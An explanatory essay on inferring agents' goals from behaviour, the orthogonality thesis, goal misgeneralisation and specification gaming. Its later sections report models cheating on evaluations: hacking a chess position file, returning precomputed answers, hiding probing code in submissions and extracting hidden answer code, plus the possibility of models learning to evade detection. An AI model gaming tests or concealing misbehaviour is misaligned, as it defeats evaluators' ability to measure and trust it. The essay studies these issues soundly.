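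The rule-follower may be a more serious rival when the policy is a whole human life. Given a program for everything a person does, adding that she has no goal takes very little extra code, and describing her as wanting only to act exactly as she does takes just a little more. The explanation most people would accept is longer, because it must specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and others, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to separate the part of each price that reflected what the buyer wanted from the part that reflected the digits, and account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats the buyer as a rule-follower with no goal can leave all of this out, because such a rule-follower makes no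 mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. The program for everything a person does may be long. If people act by applying something like a planner to something like a set of desires, the shortest program for their conduct may work in the same way. The rule-follower explanation would then contain the ordinary explanation plus some extra code, so the ordinary one would be slightly simpler. But human brains may not divide neatly that way, and even if they do, the reversed explanation is only a few bits longer than the ordinary one.

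The argument may also seem to prove too much, since someone could equally replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that happens. A physicist who only wants to predict events could use the laws or the list, but the choice of explanation matters to someone who wants to help a person, because explanations that predict the same conduct may recommend opposite ways of helping.

### Assuming that agents are mostly rational

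The American philosopher Donald Davidson discussed a similar problem about language in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on what he means by it and what he believes, and someone who doesn't know his language starts out knowing neither. Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume the speaker is mostly right and consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and work out the meanings from there. He thought interpreters had no alternative, because if we found a creature's beliefs to be mostly false or inconsistent, we would have no grounds for thinking it had beliefs.

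Daniel Dennett applied a similar assumption to agents in general in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We take this stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. Dennett thought we are justified in taking the stance when it helps us predict what the thing will do.

If we assume the woman is rational, we can rule out that she is a bungling poisoner. Successful prediction doesn't rule this out, because treating her as a healer and treating her as a poisoner who always bungles lead to the same predictions. Dennett could reply that the second description adds a needless step, and few would disagree. But an observer who accepts this reply is relying on a view about what agents are like that did not come from the woman's conduct.

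Assuming that an agent is rational also makes its mistakes harder to see. If an agent is perfectly rational, whatever it does must be what it most wanted, which is the difficulty Korsgaard found in Hume's view of ends. If it is only mostly rational, the observer needs to know when it makes mistakes, and researchers often assume that these are random. In this model, the probability of choosing an action *a* is proportional to exp(βR(*a*)), where R(*a*) is the action's reward and β measures how reliably the agent chooses what it wants. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, one with a very high β almost always takes the best option, and one with a negative β prefers the worst.

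At the bedside, a woman with R and a β of 1 gives the medicine with probability e/(e + e⁻¹), or about 88%. Halving the rewards and doubling β leaves this probability unchanged, so someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly behaves like someone who cares less but chooses carefully. Reversing the signs of both β and the rewards also leaves it unchanged, so the researcher can exclude the bungling poisoner only by assuming that β is positive.

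The model also gives wrong answers when mistakes aren't random. If a man who has resolved to quit smoking lights a cigarette every evening, each one counts in the model as further evidence that he wants to smoke.

### Statements, known errors and evidence from inside

The smoker's answer when asked what he wants is also conduct, since a complete policy includes what a person would say in answer to every question. The bungling poisoner may say she hopes the patient recovers because she is as incompetent at stating her goal as she is at killing. To use a stated goal as evidence, an observer has to assume that the speaker is sincere, knows what he wants and uses words the way the observer does. These assumptions are reasonable for most smokers, but less so for people with a cause to promote.

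Psychology also helps by identifying common biases. For example, people systematically give too much weight to immediate rewards and underestimate how long their plans will take. Armstrong and Mindermann cite programs by Owain Evans and others that are designed to infer a person's preferences and certain biases at the same time. Such a program could infer that the smoker wants to quit but is bad at resisting temptation.

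Researchers can't classify a pattern as an error without some view of what people want. We call it a preference when someone pays more for chocolate because it tastes better, but a bias when she pays more because she has just thought of a high number. In both cases, we observe only that the price she will pay changes with the circumstances. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Their subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

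Looking inside an agent may help identify its goal when watching its behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats any hand he could have except four tens, and he is betting very confidently. If she calls, they show their cards and the better hand wins the pot. If she folds, Bob wins it. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and, going by the cards, thinks four tens unlikely. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and thinks from his manner that he has them. Calling is sensible under either combination of goal and belief.

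If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to work out her goal. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But we could identify her goal this way only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. Patterns of brain activity aren't labelled, so a neuroscientist would have to decide what each one represented, probably by relating it to what Alice perceives and does.

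### What an observer can learn by assuming competence

If the observer assumes that the agent is competent, she can rule out many goals, but usually more than one remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a standard result for agents that choose in the slightly random way described above. Even if the observer knows the agent's surroundings and how much it discounts the future, she can identify its reward function only up to a "potential". Roughly, this means that she could assign a number to every place, add it to the agent's reward when it arrives and subtract it when it leaves, without changing what the agent does.

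For example, a hiker might gain 5 points when she reaches a hut and lose 5 when she leaves. If we ignore discounting, each route to the summit has the same total as before, so she has no reason to change her route. The observer can't tell whether the hiker has these extra rewards, and doesn't need to know to predict her walks on the same mountain. But suppose the observer assigns the 5 points to taking a certain path, because it leads to the hut, and a landslide then diverts the path away from the hut. The observer may now expect the hiker to follow that path to get a reward that is no longer there.

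Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict it either, because its conduct also depends on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. It knows exactly how well each works on its present patients. The observer then wants to know which treatment it would choose for people taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The system might have either of two causal models of the disease, which imply these rates of good outcomes:

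| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will give the new patients treatment B, and a system with the second will give them treatment A. An observer can't tell which model a system has from how it treats the present patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions in new conditions, and that this is easier if those conditions were already common among the cases she observed. In this example, she can't rule out either treatment.

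The problem becomes much worse if the observer may attribute any beliefs she likes. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that for any system whose behaviour involves no randomness, some combination of goal and beliefs makes exactly that behaviour the best choice. The observer can always suppose the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it does anything else. They doubt that this explanation would often be useful, but admit that their theory provides no way to rank explanations.

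### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Some researchers ask instead how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed at a particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on Dennett's idea that goals are useful for predicting behaviour. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The β model predicts its moves, with β setting how strongly the mouse favours the cheese. The mouse's score is the average log probability that the model gives to its actual moves at the best-fitting β, minus log ½, the value for a coin toss.

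| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last mouse resembles the bungling poisoner. It avoids the cheese so reliably that its moves can't be an accident, but the score doesn't distinguish it from a mouse that always gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that researchers could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. They also warn that any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score if the researcher takes its goal to be simply acting as it does. The researcher has to exclude that goal by choosing sensible ones to test.

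Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate motivation from ability. They gave language models a goal, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and compared the result with what each model could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

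Suppose a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing at random and a 17 cm tower by using its abilities fully. If it builds a 16 cm tower, it scores 0.5 for goal-directedness, because it achieved half the possible gain over random choice. A weak model can score 1 if it does its best. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, often because they measured the blocks too few times.

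The researchers tested what a model could do by giving it parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. This method is sensible, but it assumes that the model tries its hardest on the parts. A model that held back equally on the parts and the whole would seem fully motivated but less capable than it is.

Researchers have also begun to combine this kind of test with evidence from inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid towards a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Its moves alone don't show whether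 it wanted the key, wrongly believed it needed one, or was following a habit.

The researchers then trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its target. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. The map is useful because a move that looks foolish on the real grid may be sensible on the model's own map. But this interpretation assumes that the model uses the map as its picture of where it is, which is the problem of Alice's unlabelled variables again.

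Other tests measure persistence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades AI systems partly on whether they keep to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect them. A system that can restate its goal but is easily redirected gets a low grade. But such a system might be steadily pursuing another goal, such as pleasing whoever spoke to it last.

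Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and point out that researchers must settle such questions before they can calculate a number. They also imagine two mice competing for the same piece. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

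Offering the mouse different food would help show whether it wants cheese in particular, and feeding it first would show whether hunger matters. Experiments like these can rule out many explanations that combine an ordinary goal with ordinary competence, but not explanations that fit every possible experiment equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a score depends partly on the researcher's assumptions, but that doesn't mean all assumptions are equally good.

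### How people manage every day

People work out one another's goals all the time. A driver sees a woman waiting at a crossing and knows that she wants to cross, and a waiter knows what a customer means when she catches his eye. Observers often agree about what someone wants and about when someone has made a mistake. If conduct fits every goal equally well, this agreement may seem hard to explain.

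Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out one another's goals from behaviour, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observation alone, since Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to human observers too. People don't agree completely, however. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

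We have reason to trust our assumptions about other people because we resemble them. Each of us knows what it is like to want something and fail to get it, but nobody finds that they always do the opposite of what would get them what they want. Other people have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, so it would be very surprising if they always did this. Resemblance is a better reason to trust these assumptions than successful prediction. The driver correctly predicts that the woman will cross, but someone who took her for a perfect bungler trying to stay on the pavement would have made the same prediction.

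Everyday success is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks we can never know what people want, but it doesn't support the separate-evidence claim. A hospital can check a physician's competence before trying to explain a patient's death, for example by looking at her exam results. Those results are real evidence, but they show how able she is only if she was trying to pass. Likewise, because she has cured so many patients, her colleagues may be sure she wants her patients to recover, but that assumes she is good at getting what she wants. We can question any one of these assumptions by relying on others, but we can't drop them all at once.

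The argument from resemblance is weaker for agents less like us. Investigators who know how clerks and managers think may still misjudge what a large organisation is trying to do. Artificial agents can resemble people even less, and some have learned goals that their makers never intended. Someone who assumes such an agent shares its maker's goal may mistake its skilful pursuit of another goal for a series of blunders.

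## Capable agents given the wrong objective

How far an artificial agent's goal could differ from its makers' goals depends partly on whether the independence claim holds for machines, including those much more capable than any person.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human in this sense and have only one final goal, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

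His main argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, if a programmer reversed the sign of a chess program's scores, the program would look for losing moves instead of winning ones, and would be just as good at finding them.

He also tried to explain why people find the thesis surprising. All the highly intelligent agents we know are human, and humans are very similar compared with the range of minds that could exist. He borrowed Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers showing monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. A real alien would at least have evolved, so it would probably care about food and injury, but an artificial agent need not. This explanation removes a reason for doubting the thesis, but doesn't show that it is true.

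The thesis resembles Hume's view of reason, but Bostrom didn't want it to depend on that view. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs about what is good can by themselves move people to act, a very intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might never acquire those beliefs.

The orthogonality thesis also doesn't imply the no-standard claim. Bostrom discussed Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but took no position on whether the man is irrational. Bostrom's argument required only that such a man could be excellent at planning. Stuart Armstrong, in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, describes the thesis as a narrower relative of Hume's, about intelligence and final goals instead of reason and morality. He thinks even "intelligence" suggests too much, and that "efficiency" would be a better word.

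### Goals that get in the way of competence

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. So the independence claim is false if it covers every combination of intelligence and goal. But these exceptions exclude very few goals, and an intelligent agent could still have the goal of counting sand.

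*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more general objection. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Since such intelligence is "inherently value-laden", the paper considers it highly unrealistic to separate an agent's intelligence completely from its values. This may well be right about how animals became intelligent, but people use abilities that evolved for survival to prove theorems, take vows of celibacy and plan suicide attacks, so an ability can serve goals very different from the ones that explain its origin.

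Artificial agents provide some direct evidence. Engineers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and gradually changes its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that engineers can choose almost any reward and train a system to excel at getting it. The reward must not be too rare, however. A program rewarded only for proving a famous conjecture would get no reward for its early attempts, and so would have nothing to learn from.

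Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks no matter which reward it was trained on. If it could not, training for such abilities would limit which goals very capable systems end up with. However, engineers might train the abilities with one reward and then switch to another. Bostrom's thesis requires only that the resulting agent be possible, even if there is no direct way to produce it.

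### Two senses of "intelligence"

Many people who worry that AI could destroy humanity rely on the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct their argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

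They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, extended beyond the human level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to do this too. If it can, we need a new argument that it might keep any goal at all.

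Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think about all that wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters.

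Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a capable machine given the wrong goal could question that goal but would seldom change it as a result. Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips considers switching to protecting ecosystems. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips would result, so it should usually keep its goal. But switching would be the best way to get paperclips if, for example, a more powerful machine offered a mountain of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find otherwise.

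This seems to answer the objection that the line is arbitrary. A machine could think about being turned off and about whether winning matters, and have only the first thought affect its choice of move, because only the first concerns what would lead to a win.

Another of Häggström's replies is less convincing. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that plays Go couldn't realise that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström says that for this machine "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, so the statement is false, and great intelligence would only help the machine avoid believing it. But people understand what others mean by "cruel" or "unfair" even when they don't care about cruelty or fairness, and a superintelligent machine should be able to do the same. It's more plausible that the machine would understand the statement and kill everyone anyway.

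The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Müller and Cannon accept that machines with only instrumental intelligence could do catastrophic damage if people design or use them badly.

### Would a very able agent see moral reasons?

Häggström admits that his argument assumes an agent can have a fixed final goal, which is one of the things his opponents doubt. He thinks they would be right if three contested views in moral philosophy were all true in a strong enough form: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them.

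The first and third of these views have many supporters. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% favoured internalism, and about 45% favoured the opposite view. In its strong form, internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.

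Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect anyone. Internalists already have to explain people who can write excellent papers on ethics but feel no inclination to behave well, and they say these people are not making *genuine* moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a machine that states that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. Internalism would therefore change how we describe the machine but would not rule it out.

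Dung also discusses a more practical objection from the philosopher Peter Railton. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so engineers could not easily produce one without the other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from final *goals*, not from moral understanding, so an agent could be the world's best moral reasoner and still not care about acting morally. That reply is right if Railton is talking only about understanding. If he means that agents which learn to reason well also tend to learn to care, he is offering a hypothesis about how minds develop, which the distinction between understanding and caring can't refute.

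People sometimes come to care about new things by thinking about them. Dung suggests that this may not apply to our most basic goals, since nobody revises the goal of eating or breathing. Hunger strikers are a counterexample, at least for eating. His better suggestion is that humans and machines are so different that final goals might be independent of intelligence in machines even if they are not in us.

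Häggström credits Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, in which an agent that can revise its goals might start with almost any goal but end up with one of a few stable ones. The independence claim would then be true of agents at a given moment but false of agents that had been revising themselves for long enough.

### Possible and likely

Most of these replies defend a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people establish this claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that capable machines are *likely* to have hostile goals. This is a fair objection to anyone who does that, because an outcome can be possible but too unlikely to plan for, such as a random number generator producing a thousand sevens in a row.

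*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a weaker conclusion. Being very good at choosing means doesn't guarantee that a trained system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. So if most possible goals would give an agent a reason to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident, before releasing a capable system, that it won't seek power. This conclusion doesn't require an estimate of how likely bad goals are, but someone with good evidence about how a system was trained may be able to replace it with a better-informed judgement.

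*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports that, among models now in use, more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. It attributes this largely to expensive safety work by the companies that build them, and notes that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. If so, someone who infers that a model is good because it is capable may be right about today's models, but only because of their safety training, and will be wrong about a capable model whose makers skipped that work.

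### Intended, specified and learned objectives

To say that a machine has the wrong goal, one must say which goal would have been right. Three objectives are relevant, and they can all differ:

- The *intended* objective is what the designers wanted.
- The *specified* objective is what they wrote down, for example as a reward.
- The *learned* objective is what the system came to pursue.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) expresses the first two as a true reward and a proxy reward. In practice the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so designers have the agent maximise the proxy.

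*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

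Was this run a success? It was a failure by the intended objective and a great success by the specified one. The run itself doesn't show which objective the program had learned, because it might have been after targets or might simply have acquired the habit of circling the lagoon. Suppose that someone moved the targets out of the lagoon and the boat went on circling there. The learned objective would then differ from the other two:

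| Run | Intended: finish the race | Specified: score points | Learned: circle the lagoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles the lagoon, targets there | Failure | Success | Success |
| Circles the lagoon, targets moved | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Finishes quickly, hits few targets | Success | Failure | Failure |

### The agent that ignored the coin

In the real boat race, the designers specified the wrong objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a system can also learn the wrong objective from a correct reward.

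CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

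The agent's skill carried over to the new levels, but the intended goal did not. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, as distinct from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or dies. They think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about very bad results.

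The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than to run to the right. To find out, the researchers let it pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But another part of the same program, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The two parts had learned different things, so the program as a whole may not have had a single goal.

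The remedy in this case was simple. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that if coins were placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent could find them anywhere in new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a different kind of agent learned to go for the coin without varied training. This agent kept learning on the new levels, though it got no information about rewards there. But people will only think to separate the coin from the right-hand wall in training if they suspect that the two might not always be together, and more complicated environments will contain many such pairs.

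Another experiment shows that the intended objective can be unclear too. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That was a mistake only if they wanted it to find lines rather than yellow things, and the training was consistent with both goals.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. An agent meets it if it gets little reward and its path is more probable for an agent heading for some goal than for one following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for its target's old location was goal-directed. The figure was about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The test works because the researchers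 considered only goals of the form "reach this square" and assumed that an agent would usually move towards its goal. Without some such assumption, a planner that always fails on purpose would fit the path just as well.

### Cheating by current models

Recent language models have produced more complicated cases. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told several models to win a game against a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to hack the game instead of playing it, for example by altering the file that recorded the position. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. Because the instruction was to win, one could argue that the models did what they were told and the researchers specified the wrong objective.

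That defence is harder to make if a model knows that its users want something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the research organisation METR, reports that o3, when asked to write a fast program, instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. Models disavowed such strategies when the researchers asked about them. Dung's distinction between understanding what one ought to do and caring about it seems to apply, although a model's disavowal is also just something it has learned to produce.

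Some failures look more like the CoinRun agent's. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where keys were scarce and it needed them to open chests. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them long after it had enough. The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied in 2026 may have had a similar habit, since it sometimes fetched a key after they had removed the door.

### Three scores for one model

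Cheating also makes a model's capability hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that gave three very different estimates of the model's ability.

The test measures the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. This is different from how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The researchers record how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to the results, and find the length at which the curve passes 50%.

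METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

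A made-up example shows why this matters so much. Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks of each length:

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 90%, 50% and 10%, so the horizon is 8 hours. If we discard attempts that involved cheating, the rates are 90%, 62.5% and 25%. The rate falls to 50% a third of the way from 8 to 64 hours on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 90%, 70% and 70%, and the horizon is beyond 64 hours.

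| Treatment of cheating | Made-up model | GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 8 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 16 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | Over 64 hours | Over 270 hours |

Transformer notes that by the first rule, which is METR's standard one, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

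More data would narrow the intervals, but it would not show which rule to use. Anyone who measures effectiveness has to decide which goal to measure it against. The figure of 11.3 hours estimates how well the model solves problems as METR intended, while the figure of over 270 hours estimates how well it gets the test to record a success. If that was what the model was trying to do, its cheating was competent, just as the boat was good at scoring points. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls a reward "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent produced it. Such a reward for passing tests would be the same for an honest solution and a stolen answer.

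The highest figure, 270 hours, is odd even as a measure of cheating, because task lengths are based on how long people need to solve the problems properly. A person willing to steal the answer might need ten minutes for a task that takes a week to do honestly.

None of the three rules shows what the model *could* do if it tried. A model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible, in which case counting the attempt as a failure underrates the model. Researchers could repeat the tasks with clearer instructions, since METR thinks the wording affects how often models cheat. But to measure what the model could do, they would still have to choose a goal for it and assume that it was pursuing that goal.

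METR can choose a goal to measure against without approving of it, much as Aristotle could call a villain clever.

The same evaluation shows how hard it is to identify a model's goals. METR found the open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour could therefore be evidence of a good goal or of skill at hiding a bad one. METR thinks that distinguishing between the two will require deep access to a company's internal systems, not just tests before release.

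### Machines that achieve our objectives

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that his field had the wrong aim. Researchers had defined an intelligent machine as one whose actions we can expect to achieve *its* objectives, but he wrote that we should want machines that we can expect to achieve *ours*. He called the usual approach, in which engineers build optimising machines and give them objectives, the standard model. Its weakness is that engineers may give a machine the wrong objective, much as King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat because his food did too.

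The racing boat was intelligent by Russell's first definition but useless by his second. The second definition is the better guide for deciding whether to rely on a machine, but applying it requires knowing what our objectives are. Russell proposes that the machine should be uncertain about these objectives and treat what people do as evidence of them. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask its owner what he wants and to let him switch it off.

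### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies this idea to the rewards that designers write down. The machine does not take the specified reward literally. It treats that reward as evidence of what the designers wanted, given the surroundings they had in mind when they wrote it. Let *r* be the specified reward and *r\** the intended one. By Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating probabilities:

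P(*r\** | *r*) ∝ P(*r* | *r\**) × P(*r\**)

P(*r* | *r\**) is the probability that designers who wanted *r\** would have written *r*. It is high if an agent that followed *r* in the training environment would have scored well on *r\**.

Suppose designers test a garden robot in gardens that have paths but no ponds. They set a penalty of 1 for each square of path it crosses and never think about water, so water has a penalty of 0. The robot then has to cross a garden with a pond. It can go around the pond, crossing 10 squares of path, or through it, crossing 6 squares of path and 1 of water. If it takes its reward literally, it will go through the pond.

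But the designers would have written the same reward whether they valued a square of water at +10, 0 or −10, since there was no water in the test gardens. If the robot considered the three values equally likely beforehand, it still should:

| Intended value of water | Total for going round | Total for going through |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | +4 |
| 0 | −10 | −6 |
| −10 | −10 | −16 |
| Average | −10 | −6 |

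An uncertain robot will still go through, because that is better on average. It will go round if it is also cautious, for example if it chooses the route whose worst possible total is least bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise have the robot identify situations where its estimate of the reward varies a lot, and plan to avoid them.

A human assessor can reason the same way. If the robot drives into the pond, she can say that it followed its specified objective well. But the specification gives no evidence about what the designers thought of water, so she must ask them before calling the run a success.

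A robot cautious enough to avoid everything missing from its test gardens will also avoid wet leaves, a new doormat or a fallen twig. Someone could tell it which of these are harmless, but only by thinking of them in advance, and the designers failed to think of the pond. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the machine ask the designers to compare reward functions, so that it learns more about what they want. This helps if they can tell which reward function is better for situations they have never seen.

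The method also assumes that the specified reward works well in the environment the designers wrote it for, which was not true in the boat race. The reward encouraged going in circles in the game the researchers had chosen, so a program that made this assumption would have inferred that they probably approved of that behavior. To avoid this error, the program would need a more realistic account of the mistakes designers make, and it can't learn both their mistakes and their wishes from the reward alone.

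Inverse reward design also addresses only the difference between what designers intend and what they specify. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, but the agent learned to pursue something else. The requirement that a machine be uncertain about what humans want is itself a specification, and training may not produce a machine that meets it.

Making a machine uncertain about its objective doesn't help if the designers' goal is bad. If a poisoner orders a machine to "deal with" his guests, a machine unsure what he meant would ask him, and then serve him better. Russell answers that machines should consider the preferences of everyone their actions affect, including the guests. The machine or its builder then has to decide how much the poisoner's wish to kill should count against the guests' wish to live, and evidence about what each of them wants can't settle that.
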